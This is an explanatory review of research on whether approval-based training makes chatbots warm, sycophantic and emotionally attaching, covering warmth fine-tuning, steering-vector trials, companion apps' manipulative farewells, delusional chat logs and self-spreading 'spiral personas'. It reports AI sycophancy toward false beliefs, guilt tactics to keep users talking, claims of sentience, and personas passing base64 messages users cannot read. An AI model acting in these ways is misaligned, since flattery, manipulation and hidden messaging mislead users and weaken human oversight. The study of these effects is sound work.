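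Real users also rarely give approval, and only about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot received a heart. But Meta collected 100,000 hearts to train its reward model, which took up to ten turns of each conversation as input. If 2% of those hearts came from susceptible users, the model would have 2,000 examples from them, including much of what they had written. It is unknown whether 2,000 examples are enough to distinguish these users from others, but that is not obviously too few.

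### Training for warmth alone

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared publicly. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised training, in which a model copies examples and nobody rates its answers. After training, human raters confirmed that the models sounded warmer.

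Each original model and its warm version then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added an average of 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract fit the worst combinations of model and question better than these averages.

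The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Additional errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper illustrates this with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm one sympathises and agrees with the user. Sadness made a significant difference to the gap between the models, but anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not. The effect of sadness is troubling because people often turn to a friendly chatbot when they are sad.

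Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any further training would have damaged the models by training three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals and did as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had weaker and less consistent effects.

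Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes these declines. They trained three models of about 8 billion weights on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies harmed performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama, for instance, lost nine points on the test of common misconceptions in both cases. They conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the long, casual chats used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

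The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models, and the only model in their study that lost general knowledge was the smallest. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any further training, which would hide an effect of tone. The cold comparison also has a weakness, because a concise, direct style might improve accuracy by itself. The models that Shi and colleagues used already sided with the user more than 90% of the time on their sycophancy test, so there was little room for warmth to increase sycophancy.

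A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports the claim they dispute. They had GPT-4o answer the same questions twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone suited to the topic, such as a firm tone when a user was seeking agreement. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower after training on the uniformly warm answers than after training on the varied ones, by 15, 29 and 7 points. But emotional messages made their models slightly less sycophantic, the opposite of what the sadness result would suggest. Training a model to be warm regardless of the occasion does seem to make it somewhat less honest, though how much, and in which models, is less certain than Ibrahim and colleagues imply.

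### The step from approval to warmth

Neither main experiment shows that approval makes a model warmer. Williams and colleagues measured harm, deception and agreement, but not friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by training them to imitate warm responses. The best evidence that approval increases warmth comes from an A/B test with real users by Han and colleagues. They compared three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart: none, a little or more.

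The 28% rise in hearts came from the larger weight, while the smaller one produced a rise of 9.7%. The replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more positive and "bubbly" with more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers' measure of helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. The change in tone supports the first two links together, since users gave more hearts to cheerful replies and training on those hearts made the replies more cheerful.

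The same training made the chatbot more likely to try to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version that gave hearts the larger weight, which sometimes said goodbye several replies in a row. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so training reinforced farewells as well as friendliness. A chatbot that aimed to keep people talking would have asked more questions and said goodbye less often.

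Approval could therefore lead to sycophancy in two ways. Users may reward agreement itself, as the simulated users did. Or they may reward only friendliness, and the model starts to agree with users more as a side effect, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. A developer could limit the first by discarding approval of false or harmful replies, but that would do little about the second, because the rewarded replies might all be true.

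Experiments support each half of the second way, but none has tested the whole. Han and colleagues did not report whether their more cheerful versions agreed with false beliefs more often. Shi and colleagues came closest to a full test, in a preliminary experiment that rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for empathy. The model became more empathetic, less honest about its beliefs, worse at recalling facts and slightly more sycophantic. But this was a single training run, and the reward came from an automatic empathy score rather than users' approval. It is still only an inference, though a reasonable one, that users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth also made it more sycophantic.

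## Does a warm chatbot cause attachment, and does it need memory to do so?

Approval can increase attachment by making a chatbot warmer only if warmth itself increases attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. British adults talked to versions of one model that differed in warmth, and after a month, people with the warmer versions were somewhat more attached than people with the colder ones. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference.

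### One model in five degrees of warmth

The researchers, who worked at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. They changed its warmth with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

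h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the activations before the change and h′ for those after it, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the researchers add the whole vector, which makes the replies warmer, and at λ = −1 they subtract it, which makes them colder. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues assembled almost 16,000 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. This method is mathematically similar to preference training, but the researchers decided in advance which reply counted as better. The trials therefore test how warmth affects people, but not whether users' approval would have produced it.

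Besides having a friendlier tone, the more "relationship-seeking" versions of the model joked, displayed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and confided in the user. They were also more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, settings a little beyond those in the trials. Participants with a warmer model therefore probably also received more flattery, and the trials cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. Warmth and sycophancy also appeared together when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth, and quite possibly in GPT-4o.

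A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but participants could have undone it by asking the model to change its style. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly chose how warm the model was with each person, whether they talked about personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers paid the participants, who resembled the British population in age, gender and race. About 91% of those who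 began the month-long trial stayed to the end, and the drop-out rate did not depend on which version of the model they had.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means being drawn to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, may keep playing long after the game has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

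The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The figures are averages over the month, except those in the last row, which are from the end of the trial.

| What participants rated | Warm versions minus cold versions (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to and understood by it | 10.3 |
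| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance on it for advice or problems | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

Warmth increased every measure of attachment, although most effects were modest. It did not make the model seem more useful. On average, participants regarded even the warm versions as closer to a tool than a friend.

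In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, after a month, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same rate. A developer who compared the two after one conversation would therefore overestimate the lasting advantage of warmth, and most preference training relies on such brief comparisons.

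As enjoyment declined, sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both daily access to the model and a paid daily routine that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the routine cannot explain why people with warm versions were sadder than people with cold ones, since both groups lost it, but it may explain much of the rise over time. The evidence that warmth raises attachment is therefore stronger than the evidence that attachment keeps growing as enjoyment declines.

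People's sense of being understood also declined over the month, and it declined faster with warmer versions. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which warm, empathetic replies made people feel close to a chatbot, mainly because they felt understood and validated. Kirk and colleagues' results are compatible with this common explanation of how closeness begins, but people's sadness at parting did not fall along with their sense of being understood. Something else, perhaps simply habit, may help sustain the bond.

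People may misjudge their own feelings, so Kirk and colleagues also observed what participants did. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who did not (66 points compared with 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

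Goodbyes are weaker evidence about warmth. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but they also did so often with the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Some people may say goodbye out of politeness, or to see whether a curt chatbot will be nice. With the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the others.

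After a month, the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly in emotional or social health, which Kirk and colleagues scored using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. If people became attached because the model was doing them good, their wellbeing might have improved. Warm conversations briefly lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit also declined over the month.

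The trial found no sign that warmth harmed wellbeing either. Its participants came from the general population and talked to the model for less than an hour a week, so the trial could easily have missed a large benefit or harm to a few people. If it had included Brandon Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, his result would barely have changed the average across 2,000 people.

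### The most attaching dose

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. The version at λ = 0.5 produced the most engagement, attachment and wish for future companionship. People liked the warmest version less than this one and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to people's unease at robots that look almost human, and suggest that displays of emotion or claims to have lived a life put people off when taken too far. The warmest version's replies were still coherent, so incoherence does not explain the drop.

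A developer that adjusts a model's warmth to maximise approval should stop near the level users like best, which in this trial was also the level at which they became most attached. The developer would not have to measure attachment or want it. Training could also overshoot that level, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025 and at Meta when the reward model gave higher scores to a version full of emojis, but users' reactions then gave both companies a reason to correct it.

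Commercial models appear to be approaching that level. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched the steered Llama at about λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from its ordinary behaviour to the dose that produced the most attachment. Approval-based training would produce such a trend, but so would companies deciding to make their products friendlier, and the scores aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

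### One more person in every 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individual participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month. Both increased for 45% of participants and decreased for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without becoming sadder at parting. The remaining 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming.

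People with warm versions were more likely to show this last pattern. The researchers express the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine that gives the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (p_warm − p_cold)

Here p_warm and p_cold are the proportions of people who showed the pattern with warm and cold versions. The result was 23, which means the proportions differed by about 4.3 percentage points. Since 23% of all participants showed the pattern, the proportions must have been roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones.

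On these figures, warmth accounts for about one in six cases among people with warm models, so most of those who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold model too. Talking about personal matters instead of politics also produced one extra case for every 23 people. Having both a warm model and personal conversations produced one extra case for every 11.

The word "dependency" may overstate this pattern. It describes only the direction of two trends, so we can infer little from it about how strong the attachment was. The pattern could include someone who began the month almost indifferent to the model and ended it slightly sadder to leave and slightly less amused. The statistical evidence for the effect of warmth is also fairly weak (p = 0.025 in a test for an effect in one direction only).

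Talking about personal matters raised reliance by 8.6 points, three times as much as warmth did, and this gap widened during the month. People therefore seem to come to rely on a chatbot largely because of what they use it for, and warmth adds to this reliance. That fits the sceptic's suspicion that a cooler GPT-4o would also have had devoted users, though probably fewer.

### Attachment without memory

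For half of the participants in the month-long trial, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, their feelings, the advice they had received and anything the model had claimed about itself. The steered Llama received these summaries at the start of the next session, with instructions to use them. For the other half, the Llama had no record of earlier conversations.

Participants noticed whether their model had a memory. Those whose model had one gave an average score of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember them, compared with 33 for the others. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health. Kirk and colleagues describe the overall effects of memory as mostly null.

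Memory did have some effects, but they were smaller than those of warmth. It moved people's view of the model 3 points towards "friend", compared with 14.5 points for warmth, and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, compared with 11. The researchers add that memory improved some measures of the relationship.

Warmth may have partly substituted for memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with warm versions rated it 13 points more personalised than those with cold versions did. A reply that sounds personally interested can give the impression that the speaker knows the listener.

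A month of conversations with a warm model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no detectable effect a month later. Belief that AI systems really are conscious rose by about 5 points after a month with a warm model, but not after one session. The effects accumulated over the month even though the chatbot's memory contributed little to them, and it seems to have been enough that the participants remembered the earlier conversations.

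This matters for the training explanation because a model with no record of a user cannot carry a plan for that user from one day to the next. The steering vector had the same strength in every session, regardless of how the participant had reacted the day before. The model could respond to what people wrote within a conversation, but the set-up gave it no way to learn which approach had made a particular person sadder to leave.

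Memory could matter more in longer relationships than in a month of short, paid sessions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes an interview study of 25 users of Replika, an AI companion app. When updates or technical faults made the companion seem like someone else, users lost trust, grieved and sometimes ended the relationship. Continuity may therefore help preserve a bond with a particular character, even if people could have formed that bond without continuity.

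### Staying in the conversation

A chatbot can also hold people's attention without making them fond of it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with an emotional tactic to delay the departure. Some replies expressed hurt that the user was going so soon, others hinted at something the user had not yet seen, and a few described the character physically holding the user back.

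In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased chat activity up to 14-fold after people said goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

These experiments show that a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on which signal the company trains it on. Training on minutes of use could reward a guilt-inducing farewell that training on likes would discourage. When Meta trained its chatbot on hearts, it became more eager to say goodbye. The audit does not show whether the companion apps learned their tactics from users' behaviour or developers wrote them into the characters, which the companies have an obvious commercial reason to do. In either case, a longer session is poor evidence that a user is attached.

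The same caution applies to the longest conversations that researchers have studied. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations contained delusional ideas and who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, on a broad definition that included summarising what the user had said to show understanding. Every user expressed friendship or affection for the chatbot.

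After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Moore and colleagues accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but these are still correlations. People already absorbed in a conversation are more likely both to talk of love and to keep talking.

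After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This order suggests that the chatbot often returned affection the user had already offered, as one would expect of a sycophantic model, though it may sometimes have shown affection first.

These users also made up for some of the role of memory themselves, by devising rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. Many worried that someone would erase it. Because Moore and colleagues sought out people who had been harmed, we can't tell from the logs how common such bonds are or whether a less warm model would have prevented them. But the logs are evidence of how far the behaviour in the trials can go outside a supervised experiment.

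### A companion against a crossword

A smaller trial challenges worries about attachment most directly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days they stopped paying people to continue, and four weeks later they asked who had carried on.

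| Four weeks after the trial | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 65 | 65 |
| Carried on for at least a few days | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still doing it | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was in fact clearly less so. It also had no significant effect on people's loneliness or social health.

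This result can't be compared directly with the trials by Kirk and colleagues, because the two sets of researchers asked different questions. Guingrich and Graziano did not vary the chatbot's warmth. A warm chatbot may attach people more than a cold one and still bring them back less often than Wordle, which has a new puzzle every day. Continued use is also different from attachment. Someone could do a crossword regularly without being attached to it, or feel sad about losing a chatbot and still not open the app again.

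The findings conflict more over what people do next. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants who had spent a month with a warm model said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using their companion as soon as they were no longer paid to. Kirk and colleagues did not check whether their participants acted on their intentions. Without that check, the six-point rise in stated intention is weak evidence about behaviour, though it may reveal something about feelings.

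The results of other trials fall in between. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters every day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked for longer reported more emotional dependence and loneliness, but the associations were small, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer.

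A small average effect is compatible with a few users becoming very attached. Suppose that warmth raises everyone's tendency to become attached by a fifth of a standard deviation, which equals 6 points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 30. If the tendency follows a bell curve, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the original average nearly doubles, from about 1.3 to 2.6 per thousand, while the change in a typical user is hardly noticeable. The real effect may be more uneven, but the example shows why a trial of 65 chatbot users could find little while a protest movement formed around a product with hundreds of millions of users.

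### Is it really attachment?

Some psychologists doubt that any of this is attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. In attachment theory, people with a true bond want to stay close to the other party, turn to it when distressed, draw on it for the confidence to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not establish such bonds. They also did not find a distinct behavioural addiction, which would require people to lose control of their use, neglect other parts of their lives or carry on despite real harm.

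That is a higher standard than the one Kirk and colleagues applied. They asked about sadness at separation and about wanting to discuss problems with the model, which correspond roughly to two of the four functions. They did not ask in their weekly questions whether the model gave people confidence to go out and do things. Their participants may therefore have become more attached in the everyday sense, more distressed at separation and more reliant on the model, even if the reviewers are right that nobody has demonstrated attachment in the full psychological sense.

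The review also has limits. It covered work from 2010 to 2025, including physical robots and scripted chatbots as well as modern language models. The records of the original search were lost, and the review does not present its 12 studies as a complete set. Its finding that these studies fall short is a reason to use clinical terms carefully, but it is not evidence that the bonds are weak.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues the opposite, that users of companion apps show all four functions, though he concedes that the evidence is most tentative for the confidence to explore. In surveys he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology. ChatGPT users, by contrast, consistently felt less close to the chatbot than to the people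 in their lives.

Some cases are more severe. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes an analysis of posts by chatbot users, some of whom could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. One reported chest pain when not talking to it. Such posts come from people with something to report, so they are evidence that serious distress occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

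The most relevant evidence on GPT-4o in De Freitas's paper is a comparison of Reddit posts written after Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions and after OpenAI replaced its older model with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense that the companion they knew was gone. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and wanted the old version back. The typical ChatGPT user who disliked GPT-5 was therefore probably more like a disappointed customer than someone who had lost a friend, though some users were grieving.

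## Can behaviour work on users without a goal that lasts between conversations?

People in the month-long British trial became attached to a model that kept no record of them, so attachment does not require the chatbot to have a plan. Some chatbot behaviour still looks purposeful, and in a sense it may be, because training and the company behind the chatbot can give its behaviour a purpose that the model itself lacks.

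### Five places for a goal

When people say that a chatbot "wants" them to come back, they could mean any of five things.

| Where the goal sits | Example | What carries it from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of replying | The model praises every plan it reads | The weights |
| An aim within one conversation | The model tries to stop a user from leaving | Nothing, though the same aim may arise afresh next time |
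| An aim across conversations | The model is curt today because this user returns sooner after a curt reply | The weights, saved memory or text that users paste in |
| The training objective | Training raises the share of users who return within a week | The company's software and records |
| The company | Managers want more daily users | Staff, plans and budgets |

A habit is hardly a goal, but it can serve someone else's goal. A supermarket puts sweets beside the till to sell more of them, and this influences shoppers even though the shelf has no goals. OpenAI's managers set a target for daily users, so the company may have wanted people to come back without the model wanting it.

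The steering explanation requires a goal that spans conversations. A goal limited to one conversation at a time can look similar from outside. A model with the goal of prolonging each conversation would try to keep users talking every day, but it would never let a user go early today in order to see more of them next week.

### Purposes without a planner

Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. The chick is blind and doesn't know that its behaviour has this effect. The behaviour exists because earlier chicks that did the same survived more often. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason like this, which explains behaviour even though nobody ever had it in mind.

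Another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, offered a way to decide which effects supply the reason. On her account, a thing's proper function is roughly the effect of earlier things of its kind that explains why more of them exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts, while the noise made no difference. In the terms used here, pumping is a selected effect of the heart and the noise is a by-product effect.

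Preference training selects in a comparable way. When a reply scores well, training changes the weights so that whatever produced the reply has more influence in similar situations. If praising users' plans scores well, for example, the model becomes more likely to praise them. This can happen even if the model has no information about the score and no goal of raising it.

This reasoning shows that training can produce such behaviour without a planner, but not that training never produces a planner. Evolution had no foresight and still produced people, who make plans. A model whose goal was to get high ratings would also praise users' plans during training, and so would a model whose goal was to have OpenAI keep it in service. Training cannot distinguish these models from one with a simple habit of praise as long as all three give the same replies.

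Whether training produces a collection of habits or an aim depends partly on how varied the training is. Habits are enough when new conversations resemble old ones, but an aim has an advantage when the situation is unfamiliar and the model can work out what would score well. Language models have also read a great deal about ratings and AI training before preference training begins, so they could already have thoughts about approval that preference training can strengthen.

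Unlike habits and short-term aims, a lasting goal can lead a chatbot to give up approval now for a benefit in a later conversation. This creates an additional obstacle to training such a goal. If training scores each reply separately, it penalises the loss of approval and never credits the reply for the later benefit.

### An example with twenty conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives one reply per conversation. Users approve of plain replies 50% of the time, however often they have talked to the chatbot before. New users approve of a warm reply only 45% of the time, but each warm conversation makes them one percentage point more likely to approve of the next. Over N conversations, the expected number of approvals for a chatbot that is always warm is:

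approvals = 0.45N + 0.01 × N(N − 1)/2

Over 20 conversations this comes to 10.9 approvals, compared with 10 for a chatbot that is always plain. The warm chatbot has fewer total approvals at first, the same number after 11 conversations, and more from the twelfth onward. Training will therefore select the plain style if it scores only single replies to new users, but the warm style if it credits a style with approvals from all 20 conversations.

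Now suppose that new users approve of warm replies 60% of the time. Training on single replies favours warmth immediately. Users' approval still rises by a point per conversation, to 79% by the twentieth, but training would have favoured warmth even if their tastes had never changed.

| New users' approval of warm replies | What training counts | Style it picks | Style it would pick if tastes stayed fixed | Status of the change in users |
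|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | One reply | Plain | Plain | No change occurs |
| 45% | 20 conversations | Warm (10.9 approvals to 10) | Plain (10 to 9) | Selected effect |
| 60% | One reply | Warm | Warm | By-product effect |
| 60% | 20 conversations | Warm (13.9 to 10) | Warm (12 to 10) | Rewarded, but not decisive |

The fifth column follows from the third and fourth. If holding users' tastes fixed would reverse the choice, the change in those tastes helps to explain why the chatbot is warm. In the last row, the change adds 1.9 approvals, so it is not purely a by-product, but warmth would have earned more approvals than the alternative even without it.

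The finished model could be identical in all three rows where warmth wins. It has a habit of replying warmly, and it does not plan across 20 conversations just because its training counted that many. Users would not notice a difference, since their tastes change by the same amount whether or not training rewarded the change.

The evidence on real users suggests that training on single replies would have favoured warmth anyway. Meta's users gave hearts to cheerful replies, and the British participants preferred warm versions from the first session. Their preference then shrank, whereas in the example it grows. These findings suggest that attachment is mostly a by-product of training on ratings. But sadness at parting rose as enjoyment declined, so counting return visits may reward something that counting thumbs-up would miss. OpenAI did count return visits when it chose between versions of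 GPT-4o, so attachment could have been a by-product of training that its release decisions also selected for to some extent.

### When training can reward a change in users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a learning system comes to benefit from changing the people or conditions it learns from. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's results, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, which the system pursues if it then learns the behaviour. In the example with 45% approval, the incentive to change users' tastes is always present, but it stays hidden until training counts 20 conversations instead of single replies.

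To test this, Krueger and colleagues had simple programs play a game against their own previous moves. Cooperating lowered a program's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. They trained each program only on its score in the current round, and under ordinary training the programs almost never cooperated, as intended.

The researchers then added a second layer of selection. They trained many programs side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, although each one's training still counted only the current round. The second layer kept programs that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Cooperation was more common with more programs and more frequent replacements.

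A company that compares versions of a chatbot by how many users return adds a similar second layer. The game shows how such release decisions could reward a lasting change in users. But the pressure from a few short tests may be weak, because OpenAI tested only a handful of candidates at a time, and large populations made the effect stronger in the game.

One type of learner cooperated without any second layer. In three of five runs, it did so in about 80–90% of rounds. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. The benefit from that earlier cooperation arrived in the current round, and the learner credited it to its current move.

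Ratings from a chatbot's regular users could mislead training in the same way. In the 45% example, someone who has had ten warm conversations approves of the next warm reply 55% of the time. If most ratings come from such people, training on single replies will favour warmth even though new users prefer plain replies. Something else, such as the developer's instructions, has to make the chatbot warm first. After that, a change in users that began as a by-product can help keep the chatbot warm.

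Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people a topic always increased their interest in it, and people shown topics they disliked used the service less. Adding the second layer made the service predict clicks better and change users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among the more accurate systems, those with the second layer changed users more than equally accurate systems without it. The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can exploit such an influence where it exists. Attachment as a by-product is an example of behaviour that, as they point out, "may still occur incidentally" even when the incentive for it is hidden.

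Some companies now reveal such incentives on purpose. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, gives recommendations credit for what users do later, including whether they start using the service in new ways. In tests on users, this improved engagement and retention, the share of people who keep using the service. Training therefore selects lists of pictures partly for their later effects on users, even though hardly anyone would say that such a list has a plan for them.

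*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work on Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by the researchers' company, Slingshot AI. The researchers trained a separate model to read a conversation and predict 39 things the user might do, such as agree, complain, report an insight or return within a certain number of days. They scored possible replies using a weighted sum of 26 predictions and trained Ash to favour the high-scoring ones. They then compared the new version with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version increased the share of users who came back after one day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who came back after seven days by 2.60 points.

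In simulated conversations, rewarding predicted return visits alone achieved only about half the gain of the full mixture. One reply hardly changes the predicted chance that a user will return next week, so different replies earned similar rewards. Rewarding replies that the user was likely to agree with achieved about 95% of the mixture's gain. Zhu and colleagues trust their simulation to rank the methods but not to measure the differences between them, so the 95% figure is approximate.

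They rejected agreement as the sole target because they considered the result sycophantic, and because simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. They also argued that a support service can only help people who come back, and they gave weight to signs of progress in therapy. Their result suggests that a company can pursue a goal measured in days largely by training a chatbot in habits that please people within the next few messages. The chatbot would probably show no sign of looking ahead, even though the company chose its habits for their effect a week later.

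### Spiral personas

The hardest case for the training explanation is a group of personas (characters played by a chatbot) that seemed to recruit their users. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* calls them spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and awakening. In a typical case from spring 2025, a user announced on Reddit that ChatGPT had awakened, then posted long manifestos written mostly by the persona. Many of these users also published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", descriptions detailed enough to recreate a particular persona later or in another company's model. Many manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models.

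Here text from one conversation did shape later ones, and users carried it between them. The essay also reports that the suggestion to move to another company's model often seemed to come from the chatbot. In one exchange between two personas, the messages switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without converting it, so the users passing them along presumably no longer knew what they contained.

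The essay's author considers two explanations, that the personas acted deliberately or that the models produced a self-perpetuating pattern by chance. The author thinks the second is more likely in most cases, although many cases look like the work of an agent.

*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay that builds on this account, separates the persona's intentions from the reasons it spreads. On this view, what spreads is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and the persona is more like a symptom of that pattern. A persona could express only goodwill, and even mean it, while the pattern spread because it led people to copy it.

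A small calculation shows how little intention this requires. Suppose half of the persona texts in circulation include a request to pass them on. In each round of copying, a text with the request leads to 1.2 new copies on average, and a text without it to 0.8. After ten rounds, texts with the request outnumber the others by about 58 to one (1.5 to the power of ten). Nearly all the texts in a sample would then seem designed to spread, although the requests might have begun by chance in a few conversations.

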